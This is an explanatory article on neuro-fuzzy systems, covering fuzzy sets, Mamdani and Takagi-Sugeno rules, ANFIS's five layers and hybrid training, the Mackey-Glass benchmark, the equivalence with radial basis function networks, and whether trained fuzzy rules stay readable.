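# Neuro-fuzzy systems: neural networks built from readable rules, and whether the rules stay readable after training

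## Fuzzy rules and why they were put into neural networks

A neuro-fuzzy system is a neural network whose parts correspond to if-then rules with graded terms such as "warm" or "high". The rules come from fuzzy logic, which developed in control engineering from the 1960s onwards, and the method of adjusting them to data comes from neural networks. Engineers have used such systems to control machines, forecast measurements and sort cases into classes. The best known is ANFIS, the adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system, which the engineer Jyh-Shing Roger Jang published in 1993. Much of the appeal is that a person can in principle read what the network has learned, which is hardly possible with an ordinary neural network. However, the rules may not stay readable once an algorithm has fitted them to data.

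### Fuzzy sets, labels and rules

An object is either in an ordinary set or outside it. If "hot" means above 28 °C, a room at 28.1 °C is in the set and a room at 27.9 °C is not. Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, instead gave each object a degree of membership from 0 to 1, assigned by the set's membership function. In one of his examples, the set of numbers "much greater than 1", 5 belongs to degree 0.01, 10 to degree 0.2 and 100 to degree 0.95. These degrees measure how well the description suits each number. They are not probabilities, because nothing here is random.

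Zadeh called such an assignment precise but subjective. Jang and Sun (1995) add in *Neuro-Fuzzy Modeling and Control*, an early survey of the field, that different people may draw considerably different curves for the same word, such as "cold". This matters because the system computes with the curve, while a person reads the word attached to it, its linguistic label.

Two smooth curves recur in neuro-fuzzy work. The Gaussian has a centre c and a width σ:

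μ(x) = exp(−(x − c)² / (2σ²))

(Some authors leave out the 2, which only rescales σ.) The generalized bell has three parameters:

μ(x) = 1 / (1 + |(x − c)/a|^(2b))

Here c is again the centre, a is the distance from the centre at which membership drops to 0.5, and b sets how steeply the curve falls there.

For example, a fan's speed might depend on the temperature and humidity of a room. Temperature has three fuzzy sets, labelled "cool", "warm" and "hot". Their membership functions are bell curves centred on 16, 24 and 32 °C, each with a = 4 and b = 2. Humidity has two, "dry" and "humid", centred on 30% and 70%, with a = 20 and b = 2. All the fuzzy sets for one input make up its fuzzy partition. A room at 26 °C is warm to degree 0.94, hot to degree 0.16 and cool to degree 0.02.

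Neighbouring curves in this partition cross at 0.5, so any temperature from 12 to 36 °C belongs to at least one set to degree 0.5 or more. Coverage is the requirement that every possible input value belong clearly to some fuzzy set. In *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems*, a survey of fuzzy controllers, Lee (1990) generally chose a crossing level of 0.5 because it ensures that some rule always dominates.

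A fuzzy rule joins conditions to a conclusion, such as "if the room is warm and the air is humid, then the fan runs at medium speed." Each condition holds to a degree between 0 and 1, called its membership, so "and" needs a way to combine them. Zadeh took the minimum of the two memberships, and also defined their product, which is never larger. At 26 °C and 55% humidity, the room is warm to degree 0.94 and humid to degree 0.76, so the rule's firing strength, the degree to which both conditions hold, is 0.76 under the minimum and 0.71 under the product. Jang and Sun report that the minimum makes fuzzy systems awkward to analyse and give the product as a popular alternative. The product also suits systems that have to learn, because it responds to a small change in either membership, whereas the minimum responds only to the smaller one.

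Pairing every temperature set with every humidity set gives 3 × 2 = 6 possible rules. Two of them are enough for what follows.

### Mamdani rules and Takagi-Sugeno rules

Fuzzy rules differ in what follows the "then". In a Mamdani rule, named after the London engineer Ebrahim Mamdani, the conclusion is itself a fuzzy set with a label. In a Takagi-Sugeno rule, it is a number or a linear formula in the inputs. The two versions of the fan example below have the same conditions, where T is temperature in °C and H is humidity in per cent.

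| Conditions | Mamdani conclusion | Takagi-Sugeno conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| temperature is warm and humidity is humid | speed is medium (a fuzzy set centred on 50%) | speed = 2T + 0.2H − 10 |
| temperature is hot and humidity is humid | speed is fast (a fuzzy set centred on 80%) | speed = 3T + 0.3H − 35 |

At 26 °C and 55% humidity the warm rule fires at 0.71 and the hot rule at 0.13, using the product.

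The Mamdani system scales each conclusion set by its rule's firing strength, combines the results and takes the centre of gravity as the fan speed. This last step, which turns a fuzzy set back into a plain number, is called defuzzification. Jang and Sun note that if the results are combined by summing, the output is an average of the conclusion sets' central values, each weighted by the set's area times its rule's firing strength. With symmetrical sets of equal area, the fan speed is (0.71 × 50 + 0.13 × 80) / (0.71 + 0.13), or about 54%.

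The Takagi-Sugeno system needs no defuzzification. The warm rule's formula gives 53%, the hot rule's gives 59.5%, and the average of the two, weighted by firing strength, is again about 54%.

The two controllers agree at this point, and they are closely related in general. If constants of 50 and 80 replace the formulas, the Takagi-Sugeno arithmetic becomes exactly the Mamdani arithmetic above. Mamdani's rules are easier to read because a person can check words like "medium" and "fast" against experience. The textbook chapter *Takagi–Sugeno Fuzzy Systems* describes Takagi-Sugeno systems as less intuitive than Mamdani's but lists other advantages, including proofs that a controller is stable and easier fitting to data.

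A linear formula is fairly readable, and an engineer may well prefer "two points of speed per degree" to "medium". But the formula can mislead in a way the word cannot, because its coefficient describes a single rule, while the controller blends the rules. Warming the room from 26 to 27 °C speeds up the fan by about 3.1 points, more than the coefficient in either formula, because the extra degree also shifts weight from the warm rule to the hot one.

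### What a neural network brings

The ordinary neural network of the time was the multilayer perceptron. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a threshold, and passes the sum s through the S-shaped function 1 / (1 + e^(−s)); the results feed the next layer. Training uses examples with known answers and an error measure, usually the squared difference between the network's output and the right answer. Gradient descent calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Backpropagation computes these changes layer by layer, from the output backwards. When the output is a linear function of the unknown numbers, least squares is quicker, because it finds the values with the smallest total squared error in one step by solving a system of linear equations.

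Jang and Sun's central argument is that backpropagation works on any smooth model with adjustable parameters, whether or not it resembles a brain, and that a fuzzy system with smooth membership functions is such a model. Gradient descent can therefore adjust the centres and widths of those functions just as it adjusts a perceptron's weights. In a Takagi-Sugeno system, least squares can also find the coefficients in the rules' conclusions directly, because the output is linear in them when the membership functions are held fixed.

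### From a steam engine to the first hybrids

Mamdani (1974) showed that a machine could run on rules of this kind. *Application of fuzzy algorithms for control of simple dynamic plant* describes a computer program that interpreted fuzzy conditional statements to control a laboratory steam engine, with one set of rules for the heat going to the boiler and another for the throttle. Mamdani and Assilian give a fuller account in *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (1975, republished in 1999). They wrote down an operator's rules of thumb as part of a study of how a person might interact with a *learning* controller. The written rules worked "far better than expected" on their own, and hand-written rules became the main line of work for some years. The proceedings of a 1976 workshop, *Discrete Systems and Fuzzy Reasoning*, included about eight papers on fuzzy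 control, and Lee's list of milestones includes fuzzy control of a cement kiln in 1977.

Takagi and Sugeno (1985) reintroduced the use of data in *Fuzzy identification of systems and its applications to modeling and control*. Each rule's condition defined a fuzzy region of the inputs, and its conclusion gave a linear relation that held there. They also described a method for finding such rules from recorded inputs and outputs, and tried it on a water-cleaning process and a steel-making converter.

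By 1990 the main weakness of fuzzy control was that, according to Lee, there was no systematic procedure for designing a controller. The rules mostly came from interviews with operators or from an engineer's introspection, and choosing the fuzzy sets usually took "a heuristic cut and trial procedure". A few controllers did learn, such as one by Procyk and Mamdani that used a second layer of rules to revise the first, but Lee counted them as exceptions. Hudgins (1992), in *Implementation of Fuzzy Inference Systems Using Neural Network Techniques*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, pointed out that for complicated processes there may be no expert to imitate, or the expert's actions may be too complex to put into words.

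Neural networks, by contrast, learned from examples without an expert, but Hudgins described them as black boxes because their units interact at so low a level that nobody can extract usable information from the weights. A hidden unit's output is a weighted mixture of all its inputs, and there is no reason for that mixture to match a named concept. It was also hard to put expert knowledge into a network. Jang and Sun list as an advantage of fuzzy systems that they accept rules from human experts, which a neural network cannot take in directly.

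Several groups combined fuzzy rules with neural networks within about two years. In *Fuzzy Modeling Using Generalized Neural Networks and Kalman Filter Algorithm*, Jang (1991) arranged a fuzzy system as a layered network and trained it by gradient descent together with a Kalman filter, an algorithm used here for least-squares estimation. In *Neural-network-based fuzzy logic control and decision system*, Lin and Lee (1991) built a fuzzy controller as a multilayer network and derived its structure from training examples. In *Learning Fuzzy Rule-Based Neural Networks for Control*, Higgins and Goodman first learned membership functions and an initial set of rules, then compressed the rules as far as possible, and finally constructed the network. *HyFIS* (1999), which describes a later system of the same family, lists three more groups for 1992. In *ANFIS*, Jang (1993) then gave the design its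 lasting name and form.

### Rule form and understanding

Writers on these systems often conflate the claim that anyone can write the trained network down as a list of fuzzy rules with the claim that a person who reads the list understands the model.

The network can always be written as a list of rules because of how it is built. In the network that Hudgins adopted from Jang, the first layer computes memberships, the next computes firing strengths, and the later ones normalize these, apply the rules' formulas and add up the results. Each unit has a counterpart in the rules and each rule has its own units, so the network and the list represent the same function, whatever the data set and however long the training.

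Understanding a system takes more than being able to read its rules. Someone who understands the fan controller can say roughly what it will do in a new room, explain why, and notice when a rule is wrong. Whether they can do this depends on the numbers training produces, and on the reader. The early papers promised rather little here. Jang's 1993 abstract proposes a mapping built from both human rules and data, which concerns putting knowledge into the system. Hudgins did value direct access to the trained rules, but his stated use for them was export to other, more standard fuzzy controllers, which can run the rules without anyone understanding them. The stronger claim, that people can understand the trained system, tends to appear as an aside. IEEE's topic page *Takagi-Sugeno model*, for instance, says the model "retains the interpretability of fuzzy rule bases" even though formulas have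 replaced the labels in its conclusions. That may be true of some systems, but the rule form alone does not guarantee it.

Structural interpretability is how readable a set of rules is given its size, measured by the number of rules, the number of conditions in each rule and the number of fuzzy sets for each input. If every combination of sets gets its own rule, the number of rules grows quickly as inputs are added. Jang and Sun calculate that ten inputs with only two sets each produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules. Adding rules can also improve the fit, which gives designers a reason to use more of them. Hudgins trained the network on 121 data points from an existing two-input fuzzy controller and measured the average percentage error after 200 rounds. The error was 28.45% with two sets per input (4 rules), 1.69% with three (9 rules) and 0.19% with four (16 rules). These errors were measured on the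 training points, and the largest network had 72 adjustable numbers to fit 121 values, so they are weak evidence of accuracy on new inputs.

Rules are semantically interpretable if their fuzzy sets still match their labels. Suppose training shifts the fan's "warm" curve from 24 to 31 °C because this lowers the error. The rule still reads "if temperature is warm", but it now applies to rooms that most people would call hot, and "warm" and "hot" have become nearly the same set. A reader who takes "warm" to mean 24 °C will predict the wrong fan speed and will not be able to tell from the rule's text that the prediction is wrong.

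Jang and Sun describe two ways the fuzzy sets can lose their meaning even before training shifts any membership function. Splitting the inputs like a decision tree avoids the explosion in the number of rules, but it needs more fuzzy sets per input, and those sets usually have no clear meaning such as "small" or "big". The second way is a computational shortcut that adds up the weighted conclusions without dividing by the total firing strength. Jang and Sun warn that the membership functions can then lose their linguistic meaning unless the firing strengths sum to nearly 1. In the fan example they sum to 0.84, so the shortcut would set the speed at about 45%, below both the warm rule's 53% and the hot rule's 59.5%, even though each rule is still readable.

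Size can be checked by counting, but meaning is harder to check because that requires a standard for what "warm" should be, and by Zadeh's own account that standard is subjective. It could be the curve the designer drew before training, ordinary usage, or merely the requirement that "warm" stay distinct from "hot". The same trained network may meet one of these standards and fail another.

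## Building and training ANFIS step by step

ANFIS computes a Takagi-Sugeno rule system in five layers, but training can change numbers in only two of them. Layer 1 contains the curves that define the fuzzy sets, and layer 4 contains the formulas in the rules' conclusions. A label such as "warm" can lose its meaning only through changes to the curves in layer 1, so it matters what makes a training algorithm move them.

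### The five layers

A smaller version of the fan controller shows the arithmetic. Temperature t has two fuzzy sets, "cool" (centre 10 °C, width 10) and "warm" (centre 30 °C, width 10). Humidity h has "dry" (centre 20%, width 20) and "humid" (centre 80%, width 20). All four are Gaussian curves with 2σ² in the denominator, and the controller has two rules:

- If t is cool and h is dry, then speed = 0.5t + 0.1h.
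- If t is warm and h is humid, then speed = 2t + 0.5h − 10.

The table follows a room at 25 °C and 60% humidity through the layers as Jang and Sun define them.

| Layer | Formula | Cool-and-dry rule | Warm-and-humid rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Memberships | μ = exp(−(x − c)² / (2σ²)) | cool 0.325, dry 0.135 | warm 0.882, humid 0.607 |
| 2. Firing strength | w = product of the rule's memberships | 0.044 | 0.535 |
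| 3. Normalised firing strength | w̄ = w / (w₁ + w₂) | 0.076 | 0.924 |
| 4. Weighted conclusion | w̄ × (pt + qh + r) | 0.076 × 18.5 = 1.4 | 0.924 × 70 = 64.7 |
| 5. Sum | add the weighted conclusions | 66.1 (both rules together) | |

The fan runs at about 66%, close to the 70% that the warm rule's formula gives, because that rule has over nine tenths of the weight. The division into five layers is partly a presentation choice. Jang and Sun point out that merging layers 3 and 4, or normalising at the end instead, does not change the output.

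Layer 3 scales the rule strengths so that they always add up to 1, so a rule that barely fires can still determine most of the output, which a reader of the rules could easily miss. In a room at 35 °C and 10% humidity, for example, the cool rule fires at 0.039 and the warm rule at 0.002, because neither was written for hot, dry air. After normalising, the cool rule has 95% of the weight and the fan runs slowly, at about 21%, even though the room belongs to the "cool" set only to degree 0.04. This happens before any training and with sensible labels, because the two rules leave half of the possible combinations of sets without a rule. The usual remedy is a full grid with one rule for every combination, which here means four rules.

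Layer 1 contains eight adjustable numbers, a centre and a width for each of the four sets. Layer 4 contains six, three for each rule. The product in layer 2, the division in layer 3 and the sum in layer 5 have nothing to adjust.

Most people who use ANFIS today learn it through software rather than Jang's paper. MathWorks' *Neuro-Adaptive Learning and ANFIS*, the documentation for a widely used MATLAB toolbox, lists some restrictions that the toolbox adds. The system must have one output, all conclusions must be of the same kind (all linear formulas or all constants), and no two rules may share a conclusion. Because of the last restriction, every rule ends in its own formula, which makes the rules harder to read than those of a Mamdani controller, where several rules can end in "medium" and a reader has to learn what "medium" means only once.

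### Hybrid learning

If the fuzzy sets stay fixed, then so do the normalised strengths for any given input, and the output of the fan controller is

output = (w̄₁t)p₁ + (w̄₁h)q₁ + w̄₁r₁ + (w̄₂t)p₂ + (w̄₂h)q₂ + w̄₂r₂

Everything in brackets is a known number, so the equation is linear in the six unknowns. Each training example supplies one such equation. If A is the matrix of known numbers, with one row per example, and y is the column of recorded outputs, least squares gives the unknowns as (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀy, provided AᵀA can be inverted. Jang and Sun note that this solution is the best possible for the given sets. Each pass through the data, or epoch, has a forward step, in which least squares finds the conclusions, and a backward step, in which gradient descent moves the centres and widths of the sets.

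The procedure is simple enough to work through by hand if a constant replaces each rule's formula, a for the cool rule and b for the warm one. Suppose an operator set the fan to 10% in a room at 10 °C and 20% humidity, to 30% at 20 °C and 50%, and to 60% at 25 °C and 60%. The cool rule's normalised strengths in the three rooms are 0.998, 0.5 and 0.076. Least squares then gives a = 7.8 and b = 61.6.

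| Room | Operator's speed | After least squares | After the centres move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C, 20% | 10 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| 20 °C, 50% | 30 | 34.7 | 32.4 |
| 25 °C, 60% | 60 | 57.5 | 56.8 |

The cool rule's constant is already a compromise. The operator chose 10 in the first room, where that rule applies almost exclusively, but least squares gives 7.8 because it fits all the readings at once and the middle room's reading lowers the constant. Each rule's conclusion is fitted to make the blended output match the readings, and need not be the best description of the rule's own region.

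Now gradient descent moves the sets. When a set belongs to one rule only, the effect of its centre c on the output o is

∂o/∂c = w̄ (f − o)(x − c) / σ²

where f is the number the rule's conclusion gives and x is the input. A set moves most when its rule disagrees strongly with the overall output and the input lies well to one side of the centre. The algorithm adds up these effects over the three rooms, weighted by the errors, and takes a step in the direction that reduces the total. With a learning rate of 0.05, and the widths left alone for simplicity, "warm" moves from 30 to 30.6 °C, "cool" from 10 to 10.5 °C, "dry" from 20 to 20.4% and "humid" from 80 to 80.4%. The sum of squared errors falls from about 33 to about 21.

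Most of the adjustment comes from the middle room, where the predicted speed was 4.7 points too high. Moving "warm" away from 20 °C and "cool" towards it gives the slower rule more weight there. This makes sense as curve fitting, but it also makes the system's "warm" slightly hotter than before, for a reason unrelated to how people use the word. The next epoch begins with least squares on the shifted sets, and real training may repeat the cycle hundreds of times.

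Training also requires choosing how far to move at each step. Jang and Sun specify the total length of the step across all the fuzzy-set parameters. According to MathWorks, its toolbox lengthens the step after four consecutive reductions in error and shortens it after two consecutive rounds of an increase followed by a reduction.

The alternating scheme is one of five that Jang and Sun list. A designer can also

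- apply least squares once and never touch the sets;
- use gradient descent for everything;
- apply least squares once at the start and gradient descent afterwards;
- update all parameters with an extended Kalman filter, which treats the system as approximately linear at each step.

Of all these methods, only a single application of least squares leaves the fuzzy sets where the designer drew them. Jang and Sun recommend choosing a method by weighing the computation it requires against its performance. They don't mention readability, which would be another reason to choose the single application of least squares, despite some loss of accuracy.

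ANFIS can also be trained on-line, for machines whose behaviour changes while they run. On-line training updates the parameters after every observation, and a forgetting factor, usually between 0.9 and 1, gives old data less and less weight. A printed list of the rules therefore goes out of date as the machine operates, even if every rule was readable when it was printed.

### What the error measure contains

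The quantity that hybrid learning minimises is

E = Σ (d − o)²

summed over the training examples, where d is the recorded output and o is the system's. That is the whole of it. There is no term for how far a set has moved from its starting point, for how much it overlaps its neighbour, or for whether its label still suits it.

E does not depend on the rules' labels. Suppose we swap the contents of the fan controller's two rules, so that "cool" has its centre at 30 °C, "dry" has its centre at 80%, and the rule about cool, dry rooms has the formula 2t + 0.5h − 10. The other rule gets the values these replaced. The output for every possible room stays the same, and so does E, but the rules no longer make sense. Training that starts from sensible curves is unlikely to produce such rules, but only because gradient descent takes small steps from its starting point, not because E penalises them.

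Jang and Sun leave the error measure open because different situations call for different definitions, and their general derivation lets it depend directly on values inside the network as well as on the output. A designer could therefore add a penalty for drift in a "warm" curve, and backpropagation would still work. The survey does not include such a penalty.

The paper's discussion of control gives the clearest account of what training was expected to do. According to the paper, an experienced operator can usually summarise what he or she does as fuzzy rules with "roughly correct membership functions", and learning algorithms can then refine those functions systematically. This assumes that training adjusts the operator's curves only a little, so the words attached to them still fit afterwards. That is reasonable when there is an operator whose curves are nearly right. It is less reasonable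 when the starting curves come from spacing sets evenly along an axis, which is how a grid usually begins.

The rules' conclusions may start with nothing supplied by a person. According to *Frequently Asked Questions*, a help page on the toolbox's ANFIS commands, the command that builds a grid sets every coefficient in the conclusions to zero, so the system always needs training before it is useful. The page also advises having at least as many training examples as parameters, which is demanding for a grid. With two bell-shaped sets per input and linear conclusions, four inputs need 104 parameters, six need 484, and ten need 11,324.

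Training on too few examples leads to overfitting, in which the system matches the training data but does badly on new data. MathWorks warns that ANFIS tends to overfit because its structure is fixed and has many parameters, especially over a large number of epochs. It recommends holding back a second data set, watching the error on it during training, and keeping the membership functions from the epoch where that error was lowest. This is good practice and may also keep the membership functions from moving as far, but it chooses among versions of "warm" by their prediction error. The six training options that MathWorks lists are the optimisation method, the number of epochs, the error goal and three step-size settings, and none of them limits where a membership function can move.

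Jang and Sun end their survey with the problems they thought unsolved in 1995. One is choosing the structure, meaning the number of rules and sets and how they divide up the inputs. The other is slow training, since gradient descent could make the time "prohibitively long" for a complicated task. They don't list keeping the rules readable after learning. For future work, they propose replacing the product in layer 2 with an adjustable formula for "and", and letting the learning algorithm choose the best one for each application. This could improve the fit, but the meaning of "and" would then depend on the data, as would the meanings of the words in the conditions it joins.

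### Predicting a chaotic series

The best-known early result for ANFIS is on the Mackey-Glass series, which comes from an equation that Mackey and Glass published in 1977 in an article on physiological control systems:

dx/dt = 0.2x(t − τ) / (1 + x(t − τ)¹⁰) − 0.1x(t)

The current rate of change depends on the value a time τ earlier, and for suitable delays the series is chaotic, so it keeps rising and falling without repeating exactly. Neural network researchers had adopted it as a benchmark. The task Jang and Sun report was to predict the value six time steps ahead from the current value and the values 6, 12 and 18 steps earlier. They drew 1,000 examples from the series, trained on the first 500 for about 500 epochs, and tested on the rest.

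Each of the four inputs had two fuzzy sets, and every combination of sets had its own rule, which gives 2⁴ = 16 rules. The sets have 24 parameters (eight bell curves with three numbers each), and the rules' conclusions have 80 (sixteen formulas, each with four coefficients and a constant). The score was an error index, the typical size of the prediction error divided by the standard deviation of the series, so always guessing the average would score about 1.

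| Method | Training examples | Error index |
|---|---|---|
| ANFIS | 500 | 0.007 |
| Back-propagation network | 500 | 0.02 |
| Sixth-order polynomial | 500 | 0.04 |
| Cascade-correlation network (adds units as it trains) | 500 | 0.06 |
| Autoregressive model (a linear formula in past values) | 500 | 0.19 |
| Linear prediction | 2,000 | 0.55 |

ANFIS has about a third of the back-propagation network's error and uses 104 parameters, compared with about 540 for the network. On a plot, Jang and Sun's predictions look the same as the actual series.

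This was a strong result for its time. Jang and Sun did not run most of the competing methods themselves. They took the figures for both neural networks, the polynomial and linear prediction from a 1990 paper by Crowder, and matched its settings as closely as they could. The back-propagation network had more parameters than training examples, a poor setup for showing what it could do, at least with the training methods of 1990. The test also used only one series, which an equation generated without noise, so it is little guide to performance on measured data. These limitations don't make the number wrong, but they make it weak evidence that ANFIS is generally better than neural networks.

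It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from the fuzzy rules. Jang and Sun suggest that the system does well because it can represent highly nonlinear functions, has few parameters, starts from reasonable settings, and confines each rule to its own region, so that learning something new disturbs little of what it has already learned. They add that training would take ten times as long without least squares. They report no experiment that separates these causes. Their survey also describes work by Stokbro, Umberger and Hertz (1990), who modelled the same series with a network of local units that had no fuzzy labels. For the same number of parameters, that network did better when each unit's output was a linear formula instead of a constant. Local linear formulas fitted by least squares may therefore account for much of the result, and they don't require labels such as "small" or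 "large".

What would a person learn from the trained system? A typical rule has this form:

"If x(t − 18) is small and x(t − 12) is small and x(t − 6) is large and x(t) is large, then x(t + 6) = p·x(t − 18) + q·x(t − 12) + r·x(t − 6) + s·x(t) + u."

There are sixteen of these, each with its own five numbers. To work out how a small rise in the current value changes the forecast, a reader has to blend sixteen values of s and, as with the fan, allow for the shift in weight between rules. Bell curves never quite reach zero, so all sixteen rules always contribute. The series varies smoothly, so a pattern like small, large, small, large at intervals of six steps probably never occurs in it. That pattern still has a rule with five numbers, and least squares must have set them from examples in which the rule hardly fired.

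However, a few rules usually dominate at any one moment, as the warm rule does in the fan example, so a person could explain a single forecast by quoting two or three formulas. That is more explanation than the 540 weights of the back-propagation network offer, but explaining forecasts one at a time does not add up to an understanding of the series. Jang and Sun's survey plots the predictions and the errors but prints none of the sixteen rules. The rules were used to build an accurate predictor, and as far as the survey shows, nobody needed to read them.

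### The equivalence with radial basis function networks

The network that Stokbro and his co-authors extended was a radial basis function network, a type that researchers developed without any reference to fuzzy logic. Its inspiration was partly biological: some cells in the brain respond only to stimuli within a limited region. Each hidden unit has a centre in the space of inputs and responds most strongly when the input is exactly there. With a Gaussian response, unit i gives

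wᵢ = exp(−‖x − cᵢ‖² / σᵢ²)

where ‖x − cᵢ‖ is the ordinary distance between the input and the centre. Each unit also has an output value fᵢ, and the network's output is either the sum of the products wᵢfᵢ or their weighted average.

Jang and Sun (1993), in *Functional equivalence between radial basis function networks and fuzzy inference systems*, showed that such a network and a fuzzy rule system can compute the same thing. Andersen, Lotfi and Westphal (1998), in *Comments on "Functional Equivalence Between Radial Basis Function Networks and Fuzzy Inference Systems"*, quote the five conditions:

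1. The network has as many units as the fuzzy system has rules.
2. Each rule's conclusion is a constant.
3. The membership functions within each rule are Gaussians of the same width.
4. The firing strength is the product of the memberships.
5. Both systems combine their results in the same way, by weighted sum or by weighted average.

The reason is one line of algebra. Multiplying two Gaussians adds their exponents, so

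exp(−(t − c₁)²/σ²) × exp(−(h − c₂)²/σ²) = exp(−[(t − c₁)² + (h − c₂)²]/σ²)

and the sum in square brackets is the squared distance from the point (t, h) to the point (c₁, c₂). A rule's firing strength is thus the response of a unit centred at (c₁, c₂). The fan example breaks the third condition, since "cool" has width 10 and "dry" has width 20, but measuring humidity in steps of 2% repairs it. The cool rule becomes a unit centred at (10, 10) and the warm rule one centred at (30, 40), both with width 10. The example also breaks the second condition because its conclusions are formulas, but a network with linear outputs of the kind Stokbro and his co-authors used takes care of that.

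The result is useful in practice, since a training method for one kind of system can serve the other. It bears on readability in a less welcome way. Researchers built radial basis function networks to approximate functions, and nobody promised that a person could read them. Yet under these conditions each unit is already a fuzzy rule, and all it lacks is a word for each curve. If the equivalence holds, then the rule form cannot be what makes ANFIS readable, because a network that no one designed for reading has the same form. Whatever readability there is must come from the words and from how well the curves fit them. (The same observation underlies some methods of extracting rules from trained networks.)

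Andersen and colleagues objected that the five conditions are not enough once training starts. They converted a fuzzy system with two inputs, two sets per input and all four rules into a radial basis function network with four units. Each set appears in two rules, so the four centres must sit at the corners of a rectangle. The widths within each rule must also match, so the shared sets force all the widths to be equal. A learning algorithm for the network breaks both restrictions because it adjusts each centre and width separately, and afterwards the centres no longer form a rectangle.

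Converting the trained network back into fuzzy rules now takes eight membership functions instead of four. If one of the original sets was "hot", the new system has two different definitions of "hot" for the same temperature, which Andersen and colleagues say "would generally be considered confusing". They concluded that the equivalence also requires each membership function to belong to only one rule, and that hardly any ordinary fuzzy system meets this condition. Rules such as "if temperature is hot and humidity is dry" and "if temperature is hot and humidity is wet" routinely share the set "hot".

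They also proposed a version that covers more systems. Each unit gets a separate width for each input, so the widths within a rule no longer have to be equal. But the centres must stay on a grid throughout training, and units on the same grid line must share their width in that direction. The lines can move, which amounts to moving a fuzzy set, but each unit must stay on its line.

In a reply printed with the letter, Jang said that the 1993 paper covered only the forward calculation of an output from an input, not training, which can take many forms. He conceded that training might break the equivalence when the model uses a grid, and suggested a scatter partition instead, in which each membership function belongs to only one rule. He also listed other models that become equivalent to these two under certain conditions, including mixtures of experts and kernel regression, a statistical method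 that averages nearby observations.

Both sides have a point, since two sets of finished parameters can be equivalent but need not stay so while an algorithm changes them. For someone who wants to read the rules, though, Jang's remedy brings back the original difficulty. A scatter partition with sixteen rules can have sixteen different curves for temperature, which is too many to name with everyday words between "cold" and "hot". ANFIS on a grid avoids this because every rule about cool rooms takes its membership from the same node in layer 1. Training may move "cool", but it moves it for all the rules together, so "cool" always has a single definition. The drawback is that the grid needs a rule for every combination of sets, including combinations that never occur.

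## Choosing the rules and the architecture: NEFCLASS and other designs

Other designers in the 1990s made different trade-offs from the ANFIS grid. They had to decide where the rules come from, whether the rules share their fuzzy sets, and what form the "then" part of each rule takes. Each decision affects how readable the rules are, even if training never changes the fuzzy sets.

### Where the rules come from

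The oldest source of rules is an expert. Rules that a person writes are readable from the start because they begin as words, and a person is unlikely to write more than a few dozen. But they cover only the situations the writer thought of, which is why the two-rule fan controller ran slowly in a hot, dry room.

A full grid needs no expert and leaves no combination out. With m sets on each of n inputs it has mⁿ rules:

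| Inputs | 2 sets each | 3 sets each | 5 sets each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 25 |
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 625 |
| 6 | 64 | 729 | 15,625 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 9,765,625 |

Nine rules fit into a three-by-three table, which a person can scan for odd entries. Three sets on each of ten inputs give 59,049 rules, which would take about 164 hours to read at ten seconds each. Linear conclusions would add 11 coefficients per rule, or about 650,000 numbers in all. Large grids also need more data. Each example lies mainly in one cell of the grid, so 1,000 examples leave at least 58,049 rules without an example of their own, and the conclusions of those rules depend only on the faint overlap with neighbouring cells.

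Clustering puts rules only where there are data. *Learning Fuzzy Systems* (Kruse, 2021), a lecture by one of the developers of NEFCLASS, describes a project at the German Aerospace Center to predict the share of transfer passengers on a flight from the size of the aircraft, the distance and the departure time. The fuzzy c-means algorithm sorted the flights into 18 clusters, giving every flight a degree of membership in each. To turn a cluster into a rule, the procedure projects its memberships onto each input axis, where they form a bump, and replaces the bump with a simple curve.

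The number of rules now depends on the number of clusters and no longer grows rapidly with the number of inputs. But the rules are harder to read because each cluster leaves its own curve on each axis. The rules in the project had conditions such as "paxmax1" and "time1", which are serial numbers for curves. To explain two of them, Kruse had to go back to the curves and write a readable rule by hand: aircraft for 80 to 200 passengers, on short or medium distances and leaving late at night, usually carry 80–90% transfer passengers. Projection also loses the shape of a cluster, so one that runs diagonally across two inputs becomes a box whose corners may contain no data.

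In a compromise that Wang and Mendel published in 1992, the designer lays out sets as for a grid, but the procedure creates a rule only where an example falls. Suppose an operator ran the fan at 54% in a room at 26 °C and 55% humidity. The best-fitting sets are "warm", "humid" and "medium", so the example becomes the rule "if the room is warm and the air is humid, then the speed is medium". If two examples produce rules with the same conditions but different conclusions, the procedure keeps the rule whose example fits its sets better. Kim and Kasabov (1999) based the rule-finding part of their HyFIS system on this method. In *Hybrid Neuro-Fuzzy Inference Systems and Their Applications for On-line Adaptive Learning*, they point out that it needs one pass through the data and none of the slow training of neural networks. The method never produces more rules than examples, and it keeps the designer's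 own words. However, a new input that falls in an empty cell has no rule written for it.

### One "warm" or many

Grid rules usually share fuzzy sets, while each cluster rule has its own. A cluster-based system with 18 rules and three inputs can have 54 different curves in its conditions. A grid with three sets for each of those inputs has nine.

Sharing fuzzy sets between rules can reduce accuracy. If the best boundary for "warm" is 22 °C in humid air and 25 °C in dry air, private sets can fit both, but a shared set must use a single boundary. Correcting an error in one rule also changes the word's meaning in every other rule that uses it. With shared sets, though, a reader has only nine curves to learn and can compare two rules that differ in a single word. With private sets, the same word can mean different things in different rules, which Andersen and colleagues objected to, and the text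 of the rules doesn't show this.

In *Neuro-Fuzzy Control Based on the NEFCON-Model Under MATLAB/SIMULINK* (1997), Nürnberger, Nauck and Kruse let several connections in the network share one curve. They say that these shared weights "ensure the integrity of the rulebase". A designer can also start with separate fuzzy sets for each rule and merge the similar ones afterwards, as the passenger project did.

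### What follows the "then"

Labelled conclusions are the easiest to read but the hardest to train. They have no coefficients for least squares to solve for, and gradient descent needs an output that changes smoothly, while Mamdani systems often use minima and maxima, whose slopes can change abruptly. Kruse therefore recommends heuristic procedures for Mamdani rules. Constants fall between labels and formulas. Kim and Kasabov treat a constant as a labelled set shrunk to a single point, but training can give every rule its own constant, so that "medium" becomes 47.3 in one rule and 51.8 in another. Formulas usually fit best, but the reader has to calculate each rule's conclusion.

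The well-known systems of the decade chose as follows:

| System | Source of the rules | Conclusions | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Lee's network (1991) | unsupervised learning on the data | labels | backpropagation |
| GARIC (1992) | the designer | labels | reinforcement |
| Wang and Mendel's method (1992) | grid cells that contain examples | labels | a single pass |
| ANFIS (1993) | usually a full grid | formulas | least squares and gradient descent |
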